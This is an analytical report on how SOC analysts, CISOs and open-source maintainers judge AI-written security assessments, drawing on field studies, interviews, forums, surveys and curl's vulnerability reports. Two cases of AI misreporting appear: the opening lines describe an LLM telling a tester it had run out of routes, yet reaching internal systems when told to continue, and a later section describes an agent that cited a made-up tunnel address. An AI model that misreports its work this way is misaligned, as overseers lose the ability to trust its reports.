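A claim that there is nothing left to find is much harder to check. The LLM told two of the testers that it had run out of promising routes. One accepted this and stopped, while the other asked it to keep looking, and it then reached the internal systems.

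## What analysts kept from an AI's investigation reports

Most SOC alerts turn out to be harmless, so most tickets end with a claim that there is nothing more to find. In the field study by Banstola and colleagues, an AI agent investigated alerts at a university SOC and drafted the reports that analysts file to close a ticket. Analysts reused text from 91% of the drafts but agreed with the agent's verdict in only 67% of cases. Nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right.

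### An agent built inside the SOC

Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as first-line analysts in the SOC for 14 months. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and very little of it deciding whether an alert was a real attack, so they built the agent to take over the copying.

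If an alert reports that a campus computer contacted a suspicious outside address, the agent usually works through these steps:

1. It looks up the outside address in services that track malicious ones.
2. It searches the university's logs for the internal address that made the contact.
3. It finds out which device was using that internal address at the time.
4. It looks up the device's registered owner.

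The agent then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. It can search the SOC's systems but can't change anything in them, so a bad investigation wastes time but does no direct damage. The language model, usually GLM-4.7-Flash, ran on the SOC's own hardware, which kept names and addresses inside the university.

The researchers first used the agent on their own tickets. For the last four months, they offered it to colleagues with at least six months' experience, who were more likely to notice its mistakes. Six analysts chose to use it, and the study covers the 108 tickets they used it on through July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

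### How much of each draft survived

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. They agreed on a set of codes using 30 tickets, then coded the other 78 separately and made the same decision 99% of the time. But both had helped build the agent, so they could have shared a bias that high agreement wouldn't reveal.

Analysts tended to keep a draft nearly whole or replace most of it, judging by a similarity score for each pair of texts. The median score was 96.7%. The score was at least 95% in 59 tickets, below 75% in 28, and in between in 21. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it contained the same addresses and device names as the draft.

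However, the score does not reflect some important edits. It comes from the software library RapidFuzz and, according to the library's documentation, two texts score 100 if all the words in one also appear in the other. An analyst could therefore delete the agent's recommendation, or every sentence expressing doubt, without lowering the score.

According to the hand coding, analysts filed 35 drafts essentially word for word, used parts of 63 and wrote ten reports from scratch. They cut text in 41 tickets and added substantial text in 26. Analysts often removed passages but seldom reworded them, so their use of the drafts was less all-or-nothing than the scores suggest. The most common edit, made in 20 tickets, changed only the recommendation.

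### Three acceptance rates for the same tickets

Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept at least some of the AI agent's draft text in the filed report for 98 of 108 tickets (91%). The analysts filed the same verdict as the agent in 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%).

| Agent's verdict | Drafts | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Recommendation dropped |
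|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The 69% figure overstates how often analysts kept the agent's recommendations. It includes all 38 benign drafts, which recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to drop. Analysts kept the recommendation in only 36 of the other 70 drafts, or 51%.

A vendor with these results could advertise an acceptance rate of 91%, 69%, 67% or 51%, or 32% if only word-for-word reuse counted. The 91% would be the most misleading, because it would include an analyst who copied the agent's list of addresses but reversed its conclusion.

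A dropped recommendation doesn't always mean the analyst disagreed with it, either. In two of the ten malicious cases, the analyst dropped a recommendation because the action, such as disabling the user's account, had already been taken.

In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the agent. The alert had linked to background reading about a known piece of malware, and the agent wrote its report as though that malware were on the computer. In four others, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack. The agent called the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through. The agent and the analysts may have agreed on every fact and disagreed only about whether "benign" means that there was no attack or that no action is needed.

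### Why analysts wanted screenshots

The first version of the agent described its lookups in ordinary sentences, such as one saying that a service had flagged an address. The information was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it in that form, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Analysts hardly used the agent in the first four weeks.

Analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers made the agent do the same. Whenever it looked something up, a separate program opened the corresponding web page and took a screenshot. The agent's investigations didn't otherwise change. Analysts began to use the agent more, and in the last four weeks of measurement they put 48% of the SOC's tickets through it. Of the 105 tickets worked after the change, 78 had final reports that included all the agent's screenshots, and another 17 had reports that included some.

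The pictures were more trustworthy than the sentences because the model could produce only text. It could invent a lookup result in a sentence but couldn't fake a picture of the page. An analyst could confirm the result from the picture at a glance instead of running the search again.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates this advantage with a maze. A person who gets the path along with the AI's answer can check the answer by following the path instead of having to solve the maze.

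A screenshot can confirm one fact in a report without confirming the verdict. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a mistake by an early version of the agent. An alert warned of a possible attack on a database, disguised with a command called REVERSE. The agent found that security services had flagged the sender. It called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the machine. An analyst then told it to read the traffic, which was a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. A genuine screenshot of the warnings about the sender would not have shown that the verdict was wrong.

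Screenshots can also reveal a bad search. In the field study, one analyst saw from a screenshot that the agent had found nothing because it had searched only one type of log. The analyst would probably have missed this in a written result of "no matching events."

The evidence that screenshots caused the rise in use is weak. The median similarity score rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but analysts had worked on only three tickets with the agent before the change. Afterwards, they had more time to get used to the agent, and the researchers improved the layout of its reports. Convenience may also explain much of the rise. Analysts needed screenshots for their reports anyway, so getting them from the agent saved work even for analysts who never looked at them.

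People can also trust evidence without looking at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had taken those citations at random from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with valid citations more than those with random ones. They checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, although they only had to move the mouse over a number to do so.

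An analyst who signs a report has more reason to check it than a paid volunteer does, and a screenshot is easy to look at because it is already visible on the page. Analysts also added at least one screenshot of their own in 51 of the 108 tickets, which is some evidence that they did more than paste. But Banstola and colleagues don't report how often analysts examined the agent's screenshots before filing them.

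### When analysts deleted the agent's doubts

In 26 tickets, the analyst removed the agent's statement of uncertainty and closed the ticket as benign. Fifteen of these tickets involved the same kind of alert, which appears when a campus device contacts an address from Cloudflare's free tunnel service. A tunnel lets people reach a program on a private computer over the internet, through an address that contains four common words joined by hyphens.

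The agent had reason to hesitate, since attackers use these tunnels too. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on the university's network and often set up tunnels for personal use, but no system the agent could search contained this fact. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the agent reasoned correctly but didn't know how often such alerts are harmless on this campus (the base rate).

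That explanation is reasonable, but attackers who use the same service also target universities. *NodeSnake Malware Campaign* (Forret and Moller, 2025) describes malware that the security company Quorum Cyber found at two British universities within two months. It let attackers control infected computers remotely through Cloudflare tunnel addresses, one of which began with the words "sublime", "forecasts", "pale" and "scored". Trend Micro's *Analyzing a Multi-Stage AsyncRAT Campaign via Managed Detection and Response* describes attackers who used phishing emails and Cloudflare tunnels to deliver a different remote-control program. A student's project and an infected laptop could set off the same network alert.

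Local knowledge can help an analyst decide whether to investigate an alert. Suppose one tunnel alert in 200 on a campus comes from malware, and missing an infection is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Under the rule from Chowdhury and Tanvir, an analyst should investigate if the chance of an attack is above 1/101, or about 1%. Here the chance is 0.5%, so closing the ticket is sensible.

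One more fact about the device could change that decision. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is on infected devices than on clean ones. The malware at the British universities created a startup entry called "ChromeUpdater". If such an entry is 50 times more common on infected devices, finding one raises the odds of infection from 1:199 to 50:199, a probability of about 20%. The analyst should then investigate, regardless of how many students use tunnels.

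The base rate therefore justifies less work on a typical tunnel alert, but it can't show that a particular tunnel is harmless. The agent could often identify the device's owner, so an analyst could check with the owner. A sample alert in the paper includes a request for this kind of confirmation. Banstola and colleagues don't report whether analysts contacted the owners in the 15 tickets or relied on what they knew about the campus.

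### Expertise or overconfidence?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust this kind of quick professional judgement. Kahneman had mostly studied experts' errors and Klein their successes, but they agreed that the situation must contain reliable clues to what is going on, and that the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also warned that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right.

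The analysts had plenty of practice with tunnel alerts but may have had little feedback. An analyst who wrongly closes a ticket about a quiet infection may never find out, and the ticket then counts as another harmless tunnel. Even if all 15 tunnels had been confirmed as harmless, 15 cases would be too few to rule out a malware rate as high as 18%. The analysts had seen many more alerts than these, but without confirmation, those wouldn't establish the malware rate either.

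Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often expert in one part of their job and not in another. The analysts may have been very good at recognising ordinary student activity but no better than the agent at recognising malware that resembles it. If so, when they closed a tunnel ticket, they would have been using their expert knowledge of the campus but guessing whether the device was infected.

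Deleting the doubt also removes useful information from the record. If an analyst writes only that the traffic was benign, a later reader may assume that someone ruled out malware. If the analyst added one sentence saying that tunnels are common on the student network and that nobody had contacted the owner, a colleague handling another alert from the same device would know what was still unchecked.

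### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

Analysts could edit the agent's standing instructions, which set the order of its searches, when it should drop a line of inquiry, and how it should lay out its report. Analysts reached the same conclusion by different routes, and they kept several versions of the instructions for different kinds of ticket.

| Instructions used | Tickets | Median similarity between draft and filed report |
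|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a new report layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues say that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent's output as they shaped its behaviour. A simpler explanation for much of the increase in similarity scores may be that the drafts looked the way analysts wanted. In the middle row, the score was much higher than with the original instructions, even though the researchers had changed only the report's layout and not the investigation steps. The groups may also have differed in which analysts worked on the tickets and when.

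Analysts sent the agent a further message during the investigation in only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. They discarded the draft's text in four of those 17 tickets, compared with six of the other 91, probably because they were more likely to message the agent when a draft was poor. They also restarted 14 investigations, nine of them with different instructions.

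Some corrections gave the agent local knowledge, but this can be too broad. One analyst told it that everything under the university's own domain was "not malicious". As a general rule, this would prevent many false alarms about ordinary campus servers, but it would also lead the agent to clear a campus server that an attacker had taken over.

### Time saved and time left for checking

The three busiest analysts estimated that the agent saved them 30% to 50% of their time. Their median times from loading to closing a ticket were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. Nobody had timed them without the agent, so the researchers compared these times with the analysts' estimates. The analyst with the 7.6-minute median had estimated 15 minutes for a usual ticket, but the one with the 20.6-minute median had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

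The earlier paper includes a direct but very small comparison. The two researchers each worked on some of eight tickets, doing each ticket once with the agent and once without it. They reported an average time saving of about 40%, but on the second attempt they already knew something about the case. Counting only first attempts, the four tickets done by hand took an average of 15.9 minutes and the four done with the agent took 10.0 minutes, a saving of 37%. This is close to the analysts' estimates, but the two sets of tickets may not have been equally difficult.

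The short times in the field study also limit how much checking analysts could have done. The median time of 7.6 minutes includes the agent's time investigating and drafting, so the analyst may have had only a few minutes to read the draft, look at the screenshots and file the report. That could be enough to check a routine alert with clear evidence, but not to repeat the investigation.

### Were the accepted verdicts right?

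Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, since analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes. In one ticket, the agent cited a tunnel address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and an analyst discovered it was made up by asking where it came from. The researchers had the agent's search records and identified no other invented evidence in the 108 tickets.

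But analysts made 34 of the 36 agent verdicts they changed less serious, and only two more serious. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The study therefore offers some evidence that analysts question an AI's alarms, but none that they would notice when it wrongly calls an attack harmless.

Wrong benign verdicts were the most harmful errors in Bono's phishing trial, where analysts overruled about one benign verdict in six. If 5% of the agent's benign verdicts were wrong, as in that trial, analysts would have accepted about two missed attacks among the 38 tickets. All 38 verdicts could also have been right, particularly if analysts used the agent mainly for routine tickets. Analysts chose which tickets to give it, so nobody knows how it would have done on the rest.

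Agreement between analyst and agent is also weak evidence, because the analysts read the agent's reasoning before deciding. The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to rework some of the tickets, including some on which the agent and the first analyst agreed. These analysts would need the same local knowledge but would not see the drafts.

The analysts' caution may not last. They knew that the agent was experimental and that they were responsible for any mistake. Near the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust could change if a SOC officially adopted such a tool.

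Tests with known answers can measure a model's accuracy, which the field study could not. Jajodia and colleagues gave models 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and missed two attacks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 correctly and missed none. On a second set of 35 alerts, Claude judged 31 correctly but missed one of only five attacks. Each alert came with a relevant recording of network traffic, so the models didn't have to find that evidence themselves.

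*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test closer to the university agent's work. Each AI system starts with one alert and has to search a live log system for evidence. The attacks in the recorded data are already labelled, so the test can reveal those that a system wrongly dismisses. But to test the judgement behind the tunnel tickets, the data would also have to include a few infected laptops among the students' projects and what the analysts knew about their campus.

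## What practitioners and CISOs say in interviews, forums and surveys

At the university SOC, analysts reused text from 91% of the AI agent's drafts, but a filed report rarely shows why an analyst trusted a draft. To find out why, researchers have interviewed security staff, read their forum posts, worked beside them and studied the questions they typed into a model. Practitioners often say that a model doesn't know the organisation it is assessing. Some CISOs and managers add that somebody has to be accountable for the result, however accurate the model is.

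### Twenty-five people who run and staff SOCs

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine security engineers, seven analysts, four CISOs, two SOC managers and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. Each participant listed possible uses of LLMs, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewers then asked participants to argue against their own workflows and rate five risks.

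Most participants valued LLMs for repetitive work such as writing incident reports and summarising news about attackers, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Incident reports also contain judgements, so using LLMs to write them can still produce a misleading record. In Google's comparison of incident summaries, analysts complained about factual errors in 42% of the AI-written ones.

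The main technical complaint was that models lacked context. One SOC manager described an LLM that kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context, and one engineer said SOCs were failing to give the model the right data. The participants may be partly wrong about the cause, since many admitted they didn't understand what LLMs can do. Connecting a model to the backup schedule would stop that false alarm but wouldn't prevent the model from inventing a log entry.

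In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks, ahead of hallucinations. They mostly feared missing a real attack, and a few admitted that they didn't always check the output themselves. One CISO described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The phishing trial at Microsoft gives this fear some support, because wrong "harmless" verdicts led analysts to miss many more attacks. However, the researchers chose the five risks and defined them for the participants, some of whom might never have mentioned over-reliance on their own.

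A majority also wanted LLMs to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final check to a person. This is sensible when a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation, but teams that ask for this caution may trust the results less. The manager gave the backup alerts, which were also false alarms, as a reason to doubt the tool.

Many participants wanted reasons and sources so they could verify an answer. One engineer objected that LLMs can argue persuasively for a wrong conclusion, and an analyst said the sources LLMs cite aren't always reliable.

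Participants said that less expert colleagues trust automated suggestions more. Some thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought LLMs help junior staff most. If both are right, the people an LLM helps most are also the least able to check its work. The interviews can't confirm this, but in the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions similarly misled inexperienced readers more than experienced ones.

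Interviewees often recommended practices they didn't follow. Almost everyone mentioned using RAG to give a model relevant documents, but only one person reported doing it. Almost all agreed that running models on an organisation's own computers would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC. They may also have overstated how carefully they check model output. The researchers accepted only people with LLM experience and found many of them through their own contacts, so the interviews provide little evidence about practitioners who refuse to use LLMs.

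### Why Reddit posts about reliability were 95% negative

Forum posts avoid one weakness of interviews, because no researcher chooses the questions. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about LLMs in security operations from three Reddit forums, dated December 2022 to September 2025. It sorted the opinions by topic and by whether they were positive or negative.

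| Topic | Positive | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 | 36% |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 | 16% |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 | 95% |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 | 88% |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 | 87% |
| Cost | 5 | 30 | 86% |

The 95% is the negative share of 58 opinions about reliability, not the share of practitioners who find LLMs unreliable. People have more reason to post about an invented piece of malware than about a correct answer. The categories also exaggerate the imbalance. Eighteen posts praised LLMs for classifying alerts accurately or removing false positives, which is praise for reliability, but the researchers counted it under what the tools can do. Counting those 18 posts under reliability would lower the negative share to 55 out of 76, or 72%.

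Hallucinations were the most common complaint about reliability, and a few posters objected that the same request could produce different answers. Others complained about the work of checking, and one said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting an LLM's behaviour as on incidents. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that an LLM had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two. Both accounts can be true because they concern different tools and measure different things, and a team could save time on triage but lose it to corrections later.

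Posters who already used LLMs mostly chose work that is easy to check. Of the posts describing actual use, 28% concerned scripts and database queries, 26% reports, 18% triage and incident response, and 6% threat analysis. An analyst can test a script by running it, but has no quick way to test a claim that a new criminal group poses no serious threat to a company.

Role seemed to affect which products people discussed. Among posts about current use, 103 mentioned general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT and 37 mentioned specialised security products. Among posts from people still considering a tool, 58 mentioned specialised products and 28 mentioned general-purpose LLMs, and several of these posters described themselves as SOC managers. Nath and colleagues connect this to control, because an analyst can try a chatbot on one small task and stop, whereas a security platform needs a budget and access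 to company data. The managers' interest may therefore reflect their role in buying software more than their trust in it.

Nobody verified the posters' jobs, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than their colleagues. The researchers also treated each post as independent evidence in their significance tests, although posts in one thread often respond to each other. Thirty people agreeing with a complaint in one thread is weaker evidence than 30 people raising it independently.

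### Trust borrowed from colleagues

Two doctoral students spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company, where they built LLM tools with the staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how 18 participants, including the CISO and the SOC's director, went from scepticism to regular use of the tools.

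One tool wrote search queries for security logs. The students first gave it examples from a vendor's website, and analysts disliked the results. The tool couldn't read the alert under investigation, so it filled the search fields with generic or invented values. The students then added a box for the alert's log data, and the director told analysts to contribute queries from their own work. Analysts used the tool more after that. The queries had probably improved, but the director's support may also have encouraged them.

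Before adopting an output, analysts treated it as provisional and checked three things:

- whether they could quickly compare it with facts or patterns they already knew
- whether similar inputs gave similar results
- whether it saved more effort than it took to verify

Only the first of these tests measures correctness directly. A tool could pass the second by making the same mistake every time, and the third by making mistakes that are hard to notice.

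Some of the trust came from a personal introduction rather than from output. A respected employee introduced the students to the company, and mentioning that person's name was enough to get their requests approved. Analysts later dealt with the students directly, which Hahn and colleagues interpret as a transfer of trust. A colleague's recommendation is a reasonable way to judge strangers, but it is weak evidence that a particular query is right.

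The tools may have mattered most to people who knew least about a task. A new recruit regularly began investigations with a tool that drafts an explanation of an incident's cause, and suggested using it to train other beginners. Another analyst occasionally used the tools for help with unfamiliar things. A wrong explanation is also hardest to recognise when the analyst is new to the task. A senior security executive instead wanted a project that the company could repeat, make part of its normal operations and get value from.

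Hahn and colleagues judged the tools by whether people found them useful and kept using them, not by how often the output was right. The study therefore shows how a team came to accept LLM tools, but not whether the team's trust matched the tools' accuracy. The students had also built the tools, which may have made analysts more polite about them.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Query logs record what people asked a model, so they don't depend on memory. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, often questions such as what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

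Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence they can use in their own decisions. *AI cybersecurity study*, an announcement from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, presents this preference as a finding. But analysts may have had little choice, because GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's security systems, and company rules prohibited giving it confidential data. An analyst could paste in a command and ask what it did, but GPT-4 couldn't tell whether an administrator was supposed to run it, so asking for a verdict would often have been pointless even if the analyst trusted the model.

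When analysts asked about a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, explained the risk and recommended what to do next, even when they hadn't requested an opinion. Analysts asked for a verdict in 4% of queries, but the share of answers that influenced one could be much higher. The researchers used the answers mainly to understand the questions and had no record of what analysts decided afterwards.

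The logs contain a few hints about why people stop using a model. Thirteen analysts used GPT-4 for only a month or two, and nine of them showed no sign of frustration. One of the others left after two wrong answers in a row, and another left after the model refused a request. Two longer-term users carried on after apparent errors, so one mistake evidently doesn't make everyone lose trust, although some may have continued because the tool was convenient and its errors were easy to spot.

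Usage was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 analysts were in a low-use group. Singh and colleagues found that removing the heaviest users didn't change the order of the most common tasks. They reported no results by role, so junior and senior staff can't be compared. Seniority also varied little, since more than half the participants were first-level analysts and all except three interns had three to five years' experience.

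The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* classes this study as operational evidence from a vendor or preprint, a grade below peer-reviewed field trials. eSentire helped fund the study. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and an analysis of the analysts' own experiences, which could help explain why so few asked for verdicts.

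### How little researchers know about CISOs

*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) is the best academic source on CISOs' views, but it covers AI in general, not LLM-written assessments. It draws on interviews with 27 security professionals in CISO or related roles, who said how much of each of their tasks an AI could handle, on a scale from supporting a decision to acting entirely alone.

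The practitioners saw good uses for AI in monitoring systems, analysing large amounts of data and raising alarms about unusual events. They wanted people to remain responsible for communicating with stakeholders and adapting final decisions to the organisation's circumstances. Their trust depended particularly on transparency, but when deciding how much freedom to give an AI, they also weighed the type of task, the likely benefit and the risk.

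| Study | Participants or posts | CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Roch and colleagues | 27 interviews | Most participants were CISOs or in related roles |
| Thurner and colleagues | 25 interviews | 4 |
| Hahn and colleagues | 18 people in one company | 1 |
| Nath and colleagues | 892 posts | 14 posts from a forum for CISOs, with no check of who wrote them |
| Singh and colleagues | 45 analysts | 0 |

*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) adds interviews with several information security officers, a title that can be less senior than CISO. One had at most two years' experience and another had eight. The interviews covered experiences with AI, its benefits and limits, and barriers to adopting it, all of which a person could discuss without ever having read an AI-written report.

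The evaluation of ASTRAL comes closest to testing CISOs' judgement. Six CISOs rated the tool's output, but nobody checked whether the output was correct. None of these studies gave CISOs an assessment with known errors and counted how many of the errors they accepted, so these studies don't show whether CISOs over-rely on AI more or less than engineers do.

A realistic experiment would also have to reflect that CISOs often read a colleague's summary instead of the original evidence. Researchers could give them a two-page board paper with a wrong risk rating, put the technical evidence in an appendix, and record who opens the appendix and who questions or approves the rating.

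### "Is this real?" and "Can I defend this?"

Thurner and colleagues interviewed a security engineer and a CISO who had different concerns about LLMs. The engineer wanted an LLM to give reasons and sources for an assessment so that they could check the facts, and asked, "Does this decision make sense?" The CISO asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake. The CISO imagined telling a customer that criminals had encrypted its data because an LLM was wrong, and said the customer would want accountability and wouldn't care about "fancy tech."

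The CISO was talking about a customer, but a board member or an auditor could ask much the same thing. An assessment can satisfy an engineer without satisfying a CISO, and vice versa. In the payroll server example, an engineer wants to see the firewall rule. To defend leaving the server running, a CISO also needs to know who reviewed the finding, what evidence they used and who accepted the remaining risk.

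| | A record shows who checked it and how | No record of a check |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment is right | The engineer can act on it, and the CISO can defend the decision | The engineer can act on it, but the CISO may struggle to justify relying on it |
| The assessment is wrong | The CISO can defend the process, but the server is still exposed | The server is exposed, and nobody can explain why |

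The bottom-left case is dangerous because paperwork can hide it. Two people may sign a report without either checking it against the firewall, and their signatures will later make it look more reliable than it is.

Accountability can also make two people disagree about whether to escalate an alert even when they agree on the chance of an attack. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule, the threshold for escalating is about 9% when a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the CISO expects customers to react twice as badly when an AI caused the mistake, a missed attack becomes 20 times as bad and the threshold falls to about 5%. An engineer using the first threshold would close an alert with a 7% chance of being real, while the CISO would investigate it. They could trust the model's accuracy equally and still disagree, so better calibration wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

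Naming a reviewer for every verdict gives the CISO someone to hold accountable, but that person may still not read the evidence. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip one review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the LLM is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI.

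The concerns of CISOs and engineers overlap. Another CISO in the same study worried that blind trust could let a breach through, which is a concern about accuracy, and one engineer feared that mistakes would harm the company's reputation. Managers tended to emphasise the value of automation, while analysts emphasised manual checks. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to some alerts, such as when one account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Thurner and colleagues point out that they didn't design the study to compare roles, and four CISOs are too few to represent the profession.

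Accountability came up much less on Reddit, where only six of the 892 posts gave it as a reason to keep people involved. Most posts came from a general security forum, and few of the people who wrote them are likely to have to answer to a board. The interviewers also asked specifically about organisational and regulatory problems, which gave interviewees a reason to think about responsibility. Neither study can show how common the concern is among CISOs.

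### What industry surveys measure

Industry surveys reach far more people than academic interviews, but the results they report as trust can measure something else. Suppose a headline says that trust in AI security scanning has fallen to 9%, but the survey asked whether companies rely on automated scanning alone. The 9% would include a company that doubts its scanner but can't afford a human tester, and would leave out a company that expects its scanner to be right 95% of the time but has a person confirm serious findings.

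The figure could also fall without any change in trust, for instance if more customers demanded tests by people. The question measures how many companies use no other method, which is an extreme form of reliance. In the Reddit study, 200 posts described active use of LLM tools, but only five described handing whole classes of routine work to a fully autonomous system. Treating only full autonomy as a sign of trust would leave out nearly all of this use.

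Survey sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is based on answers from more than 1,500 security leaders about a year in which organisations rushed to adopt generative AI and AI agents. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it benefits if readers conclude that AI creates urgent problems or is needed to solve them. The answers may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to read the exact question before repeating a percentage.

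The large sample reduces only random error. With 1,500 randomly chosen respondents, chance alone would usually move a result by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for bias from leading questions or from a sample that leaves out companies with little interest in AI. Leaders' opinions about AI also aren't evidence of how well they judge its output, because they could answer the questions without looking at an assessment.

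Year-to-year changes can also be misleading. OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* summarises a 2026 SANS Institute survey of 536 IT and security professionals. The share of practitioners actively using AI in their security strategy rose from about half to 78% in a year, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, well above the previous year's share. The complaints included false positives, trouble spotting new threats, and confident but wrong answers.

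These results could mean that the tools got worse, that people expected more of them, or that more people had used them. If 80% of users notice serious shortcomings and non-users report none, a rise in use from 50% to 78% would raise the share of all respondents reporting them from 40% to 62%, even if the tools didn't change. This explanation holds only if SANS also asked non-users. Separate results for people who used AI in both years would be much more informative.

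Survey respondents who worry about a technology may still use it. FutureCIO's *Study finds most IT leaders worry GenAI flaws could put their organisation at risk* reports that 98% of the organisations surveyed had some form of AI in their security infrastructure and that 87% of IT leaders worried about a lack of cybersecurity accountability. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 85% had AI in their security infrastructure despite this worry. "Accountability" is also ambiguous. One person may worry that a vendor will refuse to pay for a mistake, and another that staff will stop feeling responsible for their work.

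Questions about people's own experience are easier to interpret, though they don't measure accuracy. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* describes a survey in which nearly half of cybersecurity professionals said AI had reduced their stress at work and 32% said it had increased it. The study behind the article lists validating and reviewing output as a key factor. This matches the complaints on Reddit, but a one-time survey can't establish the cause. For example, understaffing may both increase a team's stress and slow its reviews, whether or not an AI wrote the material.

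A survey could measure calibration much better by asking for a checkable number. It might ask a CISO, "Of the last 100 alerts your tool closed as harmless, how many do you think were real attacks?" Analysts could then investigate those alerts without seeing the tool's verdicts. If the CISO answers two and the analysts find eight, the CISO trusts the tool too much.

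## AI-written vulnerability reports and the people who check them

Few organisations investigate every verdict their AI tools give, so few know how often those tools are wrong. The open-source project curl comes closer than most because its maintainers investigate the vulnerability reports they receive and publish many of the results. In about a year, the AI-written reports they received went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate.

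curl is a free program and software library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions use it, and the project estimates that there are 30 billion installations. In 2019 it started a bug bounty, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities, and took reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on the reports ever since.

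### From slop to accurate reports

| Date | Reports arriving | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | More than 15% describe real vulnerabilities | Pays for the real ones |
| July 2025 | About 5% are real | Considers ending the payments |
| August and September 2025 | The first accurate reports made with AI | Makes about 50 fixes from one researcher's list |
| January 2026 | Seven reports in 16 hours | Ends the bounty on 31 January and leaves HackerOne |
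| March and April 2026 | Twice as many as in 2025, and 15% to 16% are real | Returns to HackerOne without payments |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Has 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for one release |
| July 2026 | None, officially | Refuses all vulnerability reports for a month |
| September 2026 | Anthropic reports a serious flaw | Confirms it within hours and brings a release forward |
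| October 2026 | Hundreds in recent months, all made with some AI help | Handles less serious reports in public from 26 October |
| November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic | Confirms five |

On Mastodon, Stenberg counted 520 reports in the bounty's first six years, of which he had marked only 11 as "AI slop", a common name for worthless machine-written text. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), about 20% of the reports in 2025 were slop as of July. At two reports a week, that is roughly 11 slop reports in just over half a year, compared with about three real vulnerabilities. The number of AI-written reports was probably higher, because Stenberg suspected that AI was behind some of the other bad reports too.

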